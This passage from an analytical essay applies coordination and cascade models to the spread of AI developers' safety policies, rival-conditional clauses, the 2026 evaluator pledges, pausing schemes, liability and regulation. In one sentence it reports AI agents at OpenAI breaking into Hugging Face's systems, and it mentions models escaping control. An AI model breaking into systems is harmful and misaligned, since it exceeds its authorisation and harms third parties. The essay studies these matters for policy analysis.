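Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination*, find a similar gap in financial markets. Their benchmark is a government security that banks and dealers use as a common reference, for example as collateral for loans. Each institution pays a recurring cost to remain able to use it. The benefit is b × A, where A is the share of institutions that use the security and b is its quality. Quality depends on how easily the security can be traded and how much of its promised value holders receive.

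Let F(x) be the share of institutions with a cost of x or less. The market is in equilibrium when

A = F(bA),

which has the same form as the equation for Granovetter's crowds. Zero use is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains from using the benchmark alone. If b is above a first threshold, two more equilibria exist. The one with fewer users is a tipping point, and the one with more users is stable. But with noisy decisions of the kind Blume studied, the long-run outcome is high use only if b is also above a second, higher threshold. Dong and Wu prove that the second threshold is always less than twice the first, provided that the distribution of costs has a single peak and few institutions have costs near zero.

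For example, suppose costs follow a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, which meets these conditions. Positive use is then possible once quality reaches about 1.57, but it is the long-run outcome only above about 1.74. At a quality of 1.65, a benchmark used by 88% of institutions can sustain itself, and a new one would grow on its own only after reaching 52%, but the long-run outcome is still zero use.

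A temporary subsidy can help a benchmark past its tipping point. In this example, if only 40% of institutions used the benchmark at launch, its use would decline. A payment worth 9% of each user's benefit would make use grow instead, and the government could stop paying once use passed 52%.

In the model, a benchmark can also be worth having but unable to survive without support, if its quality is between half the second threshold and the whole of the first threshold. The opposite problem can arise in the six-developer example. When k is between 14/6 and 6, "all strict" can persist even though the developers would earn more in total if all were weak. The cases differ because a developer that abandons the strict standard on its own loses all its matches, while an institution that leaves the benchmark gets a fixed payoff.

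Dong and Wu don't estimate costs or benefits from data, so we can't tell from the model whether any real benchmark is in the range where it would last but not be selected. Their second threshold, unlike the first, also depends on the assumed pattern of errors.

### Which time scale matters for AI developers?

Long-run selection is probably the least useful of these predictions for an industry that changes within months. Dong and Wu note that in the models of Young and of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the expected wait for the selected outcome grows exponentially with population size. Ellison (1993) showed that the wait is shorter when players respond to only a few neighbours.

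Even six developers might take a very long time to move from the strict standard to the weak one. Suppose k is 1.5 and η is 0.5, so that "all weak" is about 55 times as common as "all strict" in the long run. If everyone starts out strict, A, B, E and F would each switch by mistake about once in 8,100 policy reviews, and C and D far less often. If each developer reviews its policy every three months, the first mistake would take about 500 years on average.

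If η is 1 instead, the first mistake happens after five to six years on average. But "all weak" is then only about seven times as common as "all strict", so the long-run prediction favors it less strongly. By the time that prediction applied, the cost of testing and the companies involved would probably have changed.

The weak standard can also persist because selection is slow. If k were 1, the strict standard would be selected in the long run. But with η at 0.5 and every developer starting on the weak standard, it would take about 1,400 years on average before any developer tried the strict one by mistake. Over any realistic period, the standard developers already use matters more than the one their errors would eventually lead them to.

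Uncertain compliance dates and doubts about rivals can affect a single decision, so they matter even in a fast-changing industry. A standard that may soon be obsolete is also somewhat harder to adopt. Suppose two identical firms face random delays of up to a year, and the standard has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete each year. By Ostrovsky and Schwarz's formula, the benefit would have to exceed the waiting cost by about 26%, but only slightly if the firms were very patient. The model leaves out one-off costs, such as building secure access for evaluators, which a developer would have less time to recover if the standard were short-lived.

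## Have AI developers' safety policies spread in the way the models predict?

AI developers have changed their safety policies much faster than models of occasional error would predict. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and by March 2025 eleven other companies had one too. This spread is weaker evidence of a cascade than it appears, because most of the later companies had promised at a government summit to publish by a fixed date, and their policies differ so much that it is hard to call them one standard.

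### From one policy to twelve

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, slightly before Anthropic published the first one. The aim was to keep the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. OpenAI followed Anthropic before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind published its policy on 17 May 2024.

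Sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy in the same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers. Four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. At least five of the next nine policies date from that month, including those of Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

| Date | Companies with a policy |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 |
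| December 2023 | 2 |
| May 2024 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 |

The last figure comes from a later edition of the same METR report, which lists the same twelve companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen because it includes Shanghai AI Lab. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still counts twelve in a version revised after February 2026.

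All twelve companies with published policies had made the Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the promise but have not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both separately from the published policies. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither made the promise nor published a policy.

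### Do the twelve share a standard?

METR checks each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting development. The twelve policies contained 84 of the 108 possible elements in March 2025 and 89 in December. All the gains came from companies that published late. xAI and NVIDIA gained two elements each, Cohere and Meta gained one each, and xAI also lost one. Some of these changes may reflect how METR read the documents rather than new commitments.

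These counts show only that an element is present. Stelling and colleagues assessed the commitments in more detail, scoring each policy against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The first three companies to publish averaged 29%, and the other nine averaged 16%. Later companies seem to have published policies more readily than they adopted the stronger commitments in the earlier ones.

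A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the best practices and the median company is widest for governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. The best governance practices combined would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, but they have not spread.

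The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a brief policy would score badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Other rankings differ, and some place Google DeepMind well above Meta, although Meta scores slightly higher here.

Even the three earliest companies disagree about when a model is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues compare their thresholds for cyberattacks:

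- Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm. A model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.
- OpenAI's "High" level depends on ability. A model reaches it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities.
- Anthropic has no threshold. Its 2025 policy postponed the decision, and its February 2026 policy dropped the category.

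The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither rival has an equivalent of OpenAI's higher level, Critical. Agreement looks easier on AI that automates AI research, where Anterola and colleagues propose a limit, based on the pace of progress, that would cover all three companies' wording.

Policies can also weaken while the number of companies that have one stays the same. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds.

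In a threshold model, a developer is either strict or weak. But judging from the record, developers make at least two decisions, whether to publish a policy and how much to promise in it. Publishing commits a company to little, particularly when the policy says that the company "may consider" a measure, so only a few others need to publish first. A promise to pause commits it to much more, so more companies would need to make that promise first.

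### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some companies take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found six that compare the risk of their own models with that of competitors' models, three explicitly and three implicitly.

| Company | Clause introduced | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a capability threshold without equivalent ones and so poses a serious risk |
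| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable ones |

Google DeepMind removed its sentence in September 2025, but it may still lower its security if comparable public models have weaker protection. The other three companies are less direct. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while Microsoft and Amazon consider what a model adds to tools people can already get.

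We can read these clauses as published thresholds. In the six-developer example, a developer keeps the strict standard as long as at least 40% of its neighbours use it. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, a single careless rival may be enough to justify a change, so the threshold could be as high as 100%. If all six developers had a 100% threshold and A switched to the weak standard, B and C would follow, then D, then E and F, whereas nobody would follow A at the original 40% threshold. This spread to all six is the worst case, because the clauses permit a company to relax its standard but do not require it to.

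OpenAI's clause requires the company to rigorously confirm what its rival has done, judge that relaxing its own standards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. If every developer met the last requirement, one careless company could lead the others to lower their standards almost to its own level, but no further.

Anthropic's justification was that it would add little to the risk if a rival had already created the danger. OpenAI similarly says that its own safeguards could do less to reduce the risk in that case. Williams and colleagues find the argument intuitive but doubt that a company could establish the facts it depends on. Developers struggle to measure their own models' capabilities and know even less about their rivals' protections.

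They also argue that relaxing safeguards can add to the danger even when a rival is already careless. A criminal may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to switch to, or may gain by using both models together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double the chance of an escape.

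A further objection is that many small relaxations can add up, even if each company correctly judges its own contribution to be minor. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops a disease after exposure to asbestos in five mines, when the exposure from any two would have been enough to cause it. No mine could have prevented the disease on its own, yet courts in some countries would hold every mine liable.

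Anthropic's policy has moved towards conditions of this kind. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in 2024, and in February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause if its protections were inadequate. It now describes safety as "a collective action problem". In the models' terms, Anthropic started close to a committed developer and became a conditional one.

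Anthropic and its critics both fear an industry led by its least careful member. Anthropic expects this if a careful company pauses alone and falls behind. Williams and colleagues, writing before the 2026 revision, expect it if careful companies reserve the right to copy careless ones. The disagreement is largely about how rivals would respond to a pause. If some would also pause, dropping the promise to pause gives up a chance to start a cascade, but if all would keep going, keeping the promise mainly weakens the company that paused.

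Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company using one of these clauses. xAI dropped its thresholds and Anthropic dropped its cyber category by rewriting their policies instead. A published threshold is therefore an unreliable guide to when a company will relax its standard.

### The pledges of September 2026

The clearest apparent case of one developer following another came in 2026. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and employees of AI companies warned that new models might become too powerful to control. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic also committed, on its own, to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees'.

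Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access on the same day as Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his promise as a response to Anthropic's pledge. A reply within hours to a specific offer is much better evidence of influence than two similar policies published months apart.

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page document calls for internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, outside evaluation, and oversight by each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the same time, so we cannot tell from the signatures who influenced whom. Gan's model also suggests that audits alone may not slow a race.

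### What the companies had done by early December

Both companies that had made the September pledge brought in outsiders.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for a METR team | Chosen separately for each evaluator |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what it can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot lasting only six weeks. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale,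 objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators credible, but concludes that it does not fulfil the pledge.

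The two companies also gave different reasons. Anthropic cited both its September commitment and the Accord. OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in the same week, which gave the company another reason to show that outsiders were checking its work.

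Work on METR's detailed report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, began well before the September pledge, so the report was not a result of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the review is separate from the new programme. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

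Rivals may learn little from outside evaluation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A rival that wanted to respond to such a crossing would have to rely largely on METR's conclusions.

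The Accord's other signatories still had time to act. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

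Anthropic has also delayed some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, and that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between the two waiting periods suggests how much longer Anthropic would wait if its American rivals had to wait too. But the 14-day wait is only a trial, so Anthropic might later wait longer without a law.

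### Contagion or a common cause?

If two companies adopt similar rules, one may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to the same thing. These explanations predict different patterns of adoption.

| Explanation | Who adopts, and when | What they adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Companies follow the rivals they watch most closely | Particular choices copied from a rival |
| Common shock | Many act soon after the same summit or incident, whether or not they watch one another | Rules that address that event |
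| Law | Companies that the law covers act around the time it applies | The law's own requirements |
| Shared staff or ideas | Companies in contact with the source act first | Similar rules, even at companies that do not compete |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three policies one after another over eight months, which is consistent with contagion among close competitors. It is equally consistent with the companies drawing on shared ideas, since METR had proposed the concept before any of them published a policy, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI.

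The Seoul promise and its deadline better explain why the next nine companies published. If we treat the 20 signatories as a single group, two simple rules can both reproduce the rise from 3 published policies to 12 in the ten months to March 2025. In the first, each remaining company's chance of publishing is proportional to the number that have already published, and it grows from about 3% to about 13% a month. In the second, companies ignore one another, and each remaining company has a constant chance of about 7.5% a month.

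The first rule predicts about seven policies halfway through the period, and the second predicts about eight. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so we might not be able to tell which rule governed adoption even with a complete list of dates.

Over the following nine months, the first rule predicts a rise to about 18 policies and the second to about 16, but METR still counted 12 in December 2025. Neither simple contagion nor steady independent adoption explains why publication stopped. A deadline does explain it, because companies that meant to keep their promise would have published around February 2025.

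Contagion could still have played a part if the remaining companies had higher thresholds or weaker links to the rest. This is plausible, since three of the six that published nothing are Chinese, one is French and one is based in the United Arab Emirates. But a model that gives every company its own threshold can fit almost any order of adoption, so it can't be tested on a dozen companies. Nine of the twelve may have responded to a single deadline, which would make the effective sample even smaller. The Seoul promise could also have spread by contagion, with some companies signing because others did.

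Legal requirements cannot have started the spread of safety policies, although companies may have anticipated them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, appeared in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. By then all twelve policies existed. Law probably matters more for later changes. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Such fines make companies' commitments more credible but also give them a reason to commit to less.

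The wording of two policies is most similar in their clauses about rivals. OpenAI's clause appeared six months after Anthropic's and has much the same structure. In both, if another developer reaches a dangerous level without comparable safeguards, the company may lower its own and say so publicly. If OpenAI copied this from Anthropic, then permission to relax the standard spread from one company to the other. But researchers were already discussing how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, so both companies may have drawn on the same debate.

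The events of 2026 probably had several causes. The Hugging Face attack can explain why both companies wanted outside evaluators at that moment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. But the attack does not explain why Altman promised the same kind of access on the same day as Anthropic. Anthropic's example probably shaped his promise, while the Accord and the lawsuit may have had more influence on what OpenAI carried out two months later.

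Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a cleaner test of contagion. No summit or law has set that number, and the wait delays a company's own research, so a rival would not adopt it merely for appearances. If another developer adopts a similar wait before any law requires one, contagion will be the most natural explanation, unless a new incident has given both companies the same reason to wait. If rivals adopt one only after Congress acts, that would suggest developers accept outside evaluators much more readily than delay.

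## What could move developers from a weaker standard to a stricter one?

Governments, funders and developers may not want to wait for one company's example to spread. In the models, they can choose which developers adopt first, tie one developer's adoption to another's, or change how much developers gain from each standard. They can also add links between developers or help them look ahead, although either can move a group toward the weaker standard.

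### Choosing whom to persuade first

Suppose a foundation can pay a few developers to adopt the strict standard and keep it, and wants to find the smallest group that would lead everyone else to adopt it. *Controlling network coordination games* (Durand, Como and Fagnani, 2019) studies this problem for myopic players with a threshold of one half. In the six-developer example, thresholds of one half and 0.4 both require one neighbour out of two, or two out of three, so the paper's method applies unchanged. The smallest group has two members, one in each triangle.

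A single group is easy to test by letting the other developers respond until nobody else switches. But the number of possible groups doubles with each extra developer, from 64 for six developers to more than a billion for thirty. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) notes that finding the best positions for committed players is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

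Durand and colleagues search backwards. They start with every player on the strict standard and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a player at random.
2. If fewer than half of its neighbours are strict, leave it as it is.
3. Otherwise, if it is strict, make it weak. If it is weak, make it strict again with a small probability ε.

In the example, the search might switch F, E, C and B to the weak standard in that order, leaving A and D strict. Reversing these steps produces a cascade in which B follows A, C follows A and B, E follows D, and F comes last. Because the steps can always be reversed, the players that remain strict are always enough to convert the rest.

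The search can get stuck on a group that is larger than necessary unless it occasionally steps back. With these steps back, the long-run chance that the search is at a particular group of m players is proportional to ε^m, so at ε = 0.2 any one group of two is five times as likely as any one group of three. On random networks in which half of all pairs had links, the search came close to the best known answer after 100 steps per player. The groups it found grew in proportion to the network, so moving a large network of this kind takes a large group.

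The foundation's main problem is that it doesn't know the network, since for a dozen developers a computer could test all 4,096 groups. Whether a cheap plan works may depend on a single link. To hold both A and E to the strict standard while everyone else uses the weak one, the foundation would have to pay each of them just over 4 per period. It could instead pay A just over 4 and D just over 1. B and C would follow A, D would join C because the payment covered its loss from doing so, and E and F would follow D. The payments could then stop. But if B and D had a link that nobody had noticed, B would not follow A, and the cheaper plan would convert only A.

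The position of committed players matters in larger networks too, as it did for the safety zealots at hubs. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues, 16 committed players in a network of 84 converted everyone when they held the most central positions, but only a few others when they held the least central ones.

Ye and colleagues also consider it ethically difficult to control who commits, and suggest publicising that a behaviour is spreading. Some people adopt whatever is becoming more popular, even while most others still do something else, so a smaller committed group may be enough to spread it. But in their model, trend followers also abandon a declining behaviour. If developers acted this way, publicity about a company abandoning a stricter standard could undo all the good done by publicity about its adoption.

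### Promises that depend on other promises

A developer that is willing to adopt a stricter standard, but not to go first, can promise to adopt it once a stated number of others have made the same promise. This doesn't change the payoffs, but it rules out the developer adopting alone.

Suppose A, B and C are linked only to one another, with the original payoffs. All three use the weak standard, so each earns 4. By adopting the strict standard outright, A would earn 6 if both others follow, 3 if one does and 0 if neither does. B and C ought to follow, but A doesn't know what testing would cost them.

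Now A publishes a promise to adopt the stricter standard once B and C have both signed the same text. Nobody changes anything until the last developer signs, so A still earns 4 in the meantime. All three then adopt together, and A earns 6. As long as everyone who signs complies, signing can't leave A, B or C worse off.

Requiring every developer to sign gives each one a veto, so a larger group might let the promise take effect with fewer signatures. If all six developers were linked to one another, each would earn 10 while all used the weak standard. If n of them adopted the strict standard, each adopter would earn 3(n − 1), which is 9 with four adopters and 12 with five. A promise that takes effect at five signatures protects everyone who signs, even if the sixth developer never adopts. At four signatures, each adopter would earn slightly less than under the weak standard unless a fifth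 joined.

Whether the promises need enforcing depends on the payoffs. In the original game, a developer that signed and then stayed weak would match nobody and earn 0, so it has no reason to cheat if customers and evaluators can see what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a weak developer earns 4 beside a strict one, a developer that broke its promise would earn 8 instead of 6. The two that complied would earn 3 each, less than before they signed, so no developer that expected this would comply.

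Outside checks can prevent developers from secretly using the weak standard if they work quickly enough. Suppose one of three developers cheats, and the other two return to the weak standard as soon as they find out. Compared with complying, the cheating developer gains 2 per period until it is discovered and loses 2 per period afterwards. Over 12 periods, cheating from the start leaves it better off only if it stays hidden for more than six.

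Most existing clauses about rivals let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. A promise to tighten them if rivals do the same would have to define the standard exactly, or each developer could claim that the others' version didn't count.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

The same idea can apply to stopping work on a dangerous model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers pause work on similar models too once they are notified. All of them investigate, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

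In the shared-auditor version, each participating developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests all their models and tells each developer when to pause, either because its own model failed or because a rival's did. A developer with a weak standard then gains less from having a strict rival, because it can't use the pause to overtake a rival whose model failed. The contracts don't bind companies that haven't signed, and the auditor still has to decide which models are similar enough to the failed one to be paused as well.

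American antitrust law may forbid the scheme. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of them, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits, and judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
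| Developers sign a pausing contract with one another | High, because they agree to limit output |
| Each developer signs with a shared auditor | Uncertain, because one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| A law requires the pause | None |

An independent auditor with objective tests would give developers an argument for the more lenient treatment, but Felstead doesn't claim that the argument would succeed. Matching promises might also count as an agreement, even if each company published its own. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

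*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of cooperating on safety. An existing statute treats joint research ventures more leniently and limits the damages they can face, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Alternatively, developers could ask the Department to review a particular plan in advance. Guidance is quicker than legislation but offers less protection, because states and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

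Shared tests carry less legal risk than joint pauses, so developers could agree on how to measure danger and leave lawmakers to decide when they must stop.

### Changing what each standard is worth

Customers, insurers and courts can change the payoffs themselves. It matters whether a developer receives the benefit alone or only when others adopt too.

The threshold falls as a strict match becomes more valuable, but it never reaches zero. A developer that adopts alone still earns nothing from its links, so the group can stay on the weak standard however valuable the strict one becomes. Ye and colleagues use the same two-triangle network as the six-developer example, and their results imply that a split between the triangles is stable only while a strict match is worth between half and twice as much as a weak one. Doubling the value of a strict match could therefore end a split, but it couldn't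 start a cascade while every developer is still on the weak standard.

A reward that doesn't depend on what a developer's neighbours do can start the move to a stricter standard. If a government bought AI systems only from developers that allowed outside testing, the contracts would be such a reward. In the example, a benefit just over 4 would be enough for A to adopt alone. However, a government can't easily direct contracts to the developers whose adoption matters most, and a company that sells mainly to consumers may ignore the contracts.

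Insurers would have a similar effect if they charged tested developers less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already encourages companies to prevent many kinds of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurance would add the most in preventing these catastrophes, but insurers have little experience to use in pricing the risk.

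Liability makes careless developers pay for the harm they cause. Its main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000, and testing would halve that chance. Testing would save society 5 on average, but a company with assets of 100 would save only 0.5, so it would refuse a test that cost 1. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available for damages, but only up to the policy's limit.

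Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to move developers to a stricter standard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter companies from racing if everyone suffers it. If a disaster is equally likely whichever company deploys first, and equally bad for both, a company faces the same expected loss whether it goes first or lets its rival do so. Only the prize then affects its choice. This assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's choice of speed affects the danger, a high enough hazard rules out constant racing. Damages would still affect a company's choice to deploy first, because only the company responsible pays them.

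### A legal minimum as a committed neighbour

A legal minimum applies the same pressure to every developer it covers and doesn't weaken when rivals retreat. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, provide a way to represent this, although they don't discuss law. In their model, a player chooses strict when

(weight of strict neighbours) − (weight of weak neighbours) + h > 0,

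where h is an outside influence. A positive h has exactly the same effect as an extra neighbour of weight h that is always strict. If h is greater than the combined weight of all the player's real neighbours, the player chooses strict whatever they do.

In the six-developer example, suppose the law counts for as much as one ordinary link, so that complying with it is worth 3. The law isn't enough on its own, since A would get 3 by adopting alone and 4 by keeping the weaker standard. If A is committed, though, B and C follow as before. D then gets 3 from matching C and 3 from complying, against 4 for keeping the weaker standard, so it adopts, and E and F follow. Without a committed developer, the law would need more than 4/3 of the weight of an ordinary link.

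A regulator's weight as a neighbour in the network depends on the penalty and the chance that the regulator enforces it. An unenforced rule adds no neighbour, and a developer outside the regulator's reach has no link to it.

Conflicting rules can also divide a group. In an example from Arditti and colleagues, five players always end up agreeing when there is no outside influence. They still do if one player gets a certain push towards the first option, or if another gets a certain push towards the second. But if both pushes act together, the group can stay divided permanently. Conflicting American and Chinese rules might likewise divide developers, even if each set alone would have produced agreement.

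### When a weak rule lowers safety

A legal minimum may also support the weaker standard. Suppose the law accepts a developer's own report, and customers begin to treat legal compliance as good enough. The law then acts as a committed neighbour that always keeps the weaker standard. If it carries the weight of one ordinary link, B earns 4 by staying with the weaker standard and only 3 by following A, so the cascade never starts.

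*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) identifies a different mechanism. A general-purpose developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the general-purpose developer chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add.

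Let x be the safety of the original model and y the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, revenue equals y, and costs rise with the square of the safety each company adds. If they share revenue equally, the general-purpose developer earns y/2 − x² and the specialist earns y/2 − (y − x)². The formulas give these results:

| Legal minimum | Original model | Finished product | General-purpose developer earns | Specialist earns |
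|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, slightly below that level, makes the product less safe. The general-purpose developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the original model has no safety at all, so it stops investing and leaves the specialist to provide all the safety. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect.

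Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak safety minimum makes the product less safe. This minimum applies only to the specialist and requires less safety than the product would have had without it. A stricter minimum for the specialist does raise safety, although the general-purpose developer takes most of the gain.

Legal minimums on both companies' safety investment can leave both better off. Each would like the other to invest more, but neither can rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible. Laufer and colleagues prove that minimums slightly above the unregulated levels are enough to achieve this. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

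The model assumes that safer products earn more, so both companies would invest in safety even without a law. It also describes a supplier and its customer, not rival developers. Its results are therefore a reason for caution about laws that regulate only the uses of AI and leave out the underlying AI models, but they provide little evidence about a modest rule for frontier developers.

### Fewer companies or fewer resources?

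A government could instead try to reduce the pressure to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of catastrophe rise.

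The study, from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, also finds that a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI only while the number of companies stays below a critical level, but that companies above that level still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

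This critical number of companies determines whether limits on computing power make AGI safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it less dangerous when there are few, because each company can do more safety work alongside its work on speed. In that second case, a limit on computing power would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. A regulator would need to know whether the industry has more or fewer companies than the critical number to choose the right policy.

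Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would concentrate power in fewer companies and conflict with the usual aims of antitrust law. It may also overcorrect. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can cause a race to the bottom when being first is valuable, but can also make companies wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments.

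Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that a cautious public project and credible commitments could help. If one company can convincingly commit to developing AI more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit.

### The developer that adopts last

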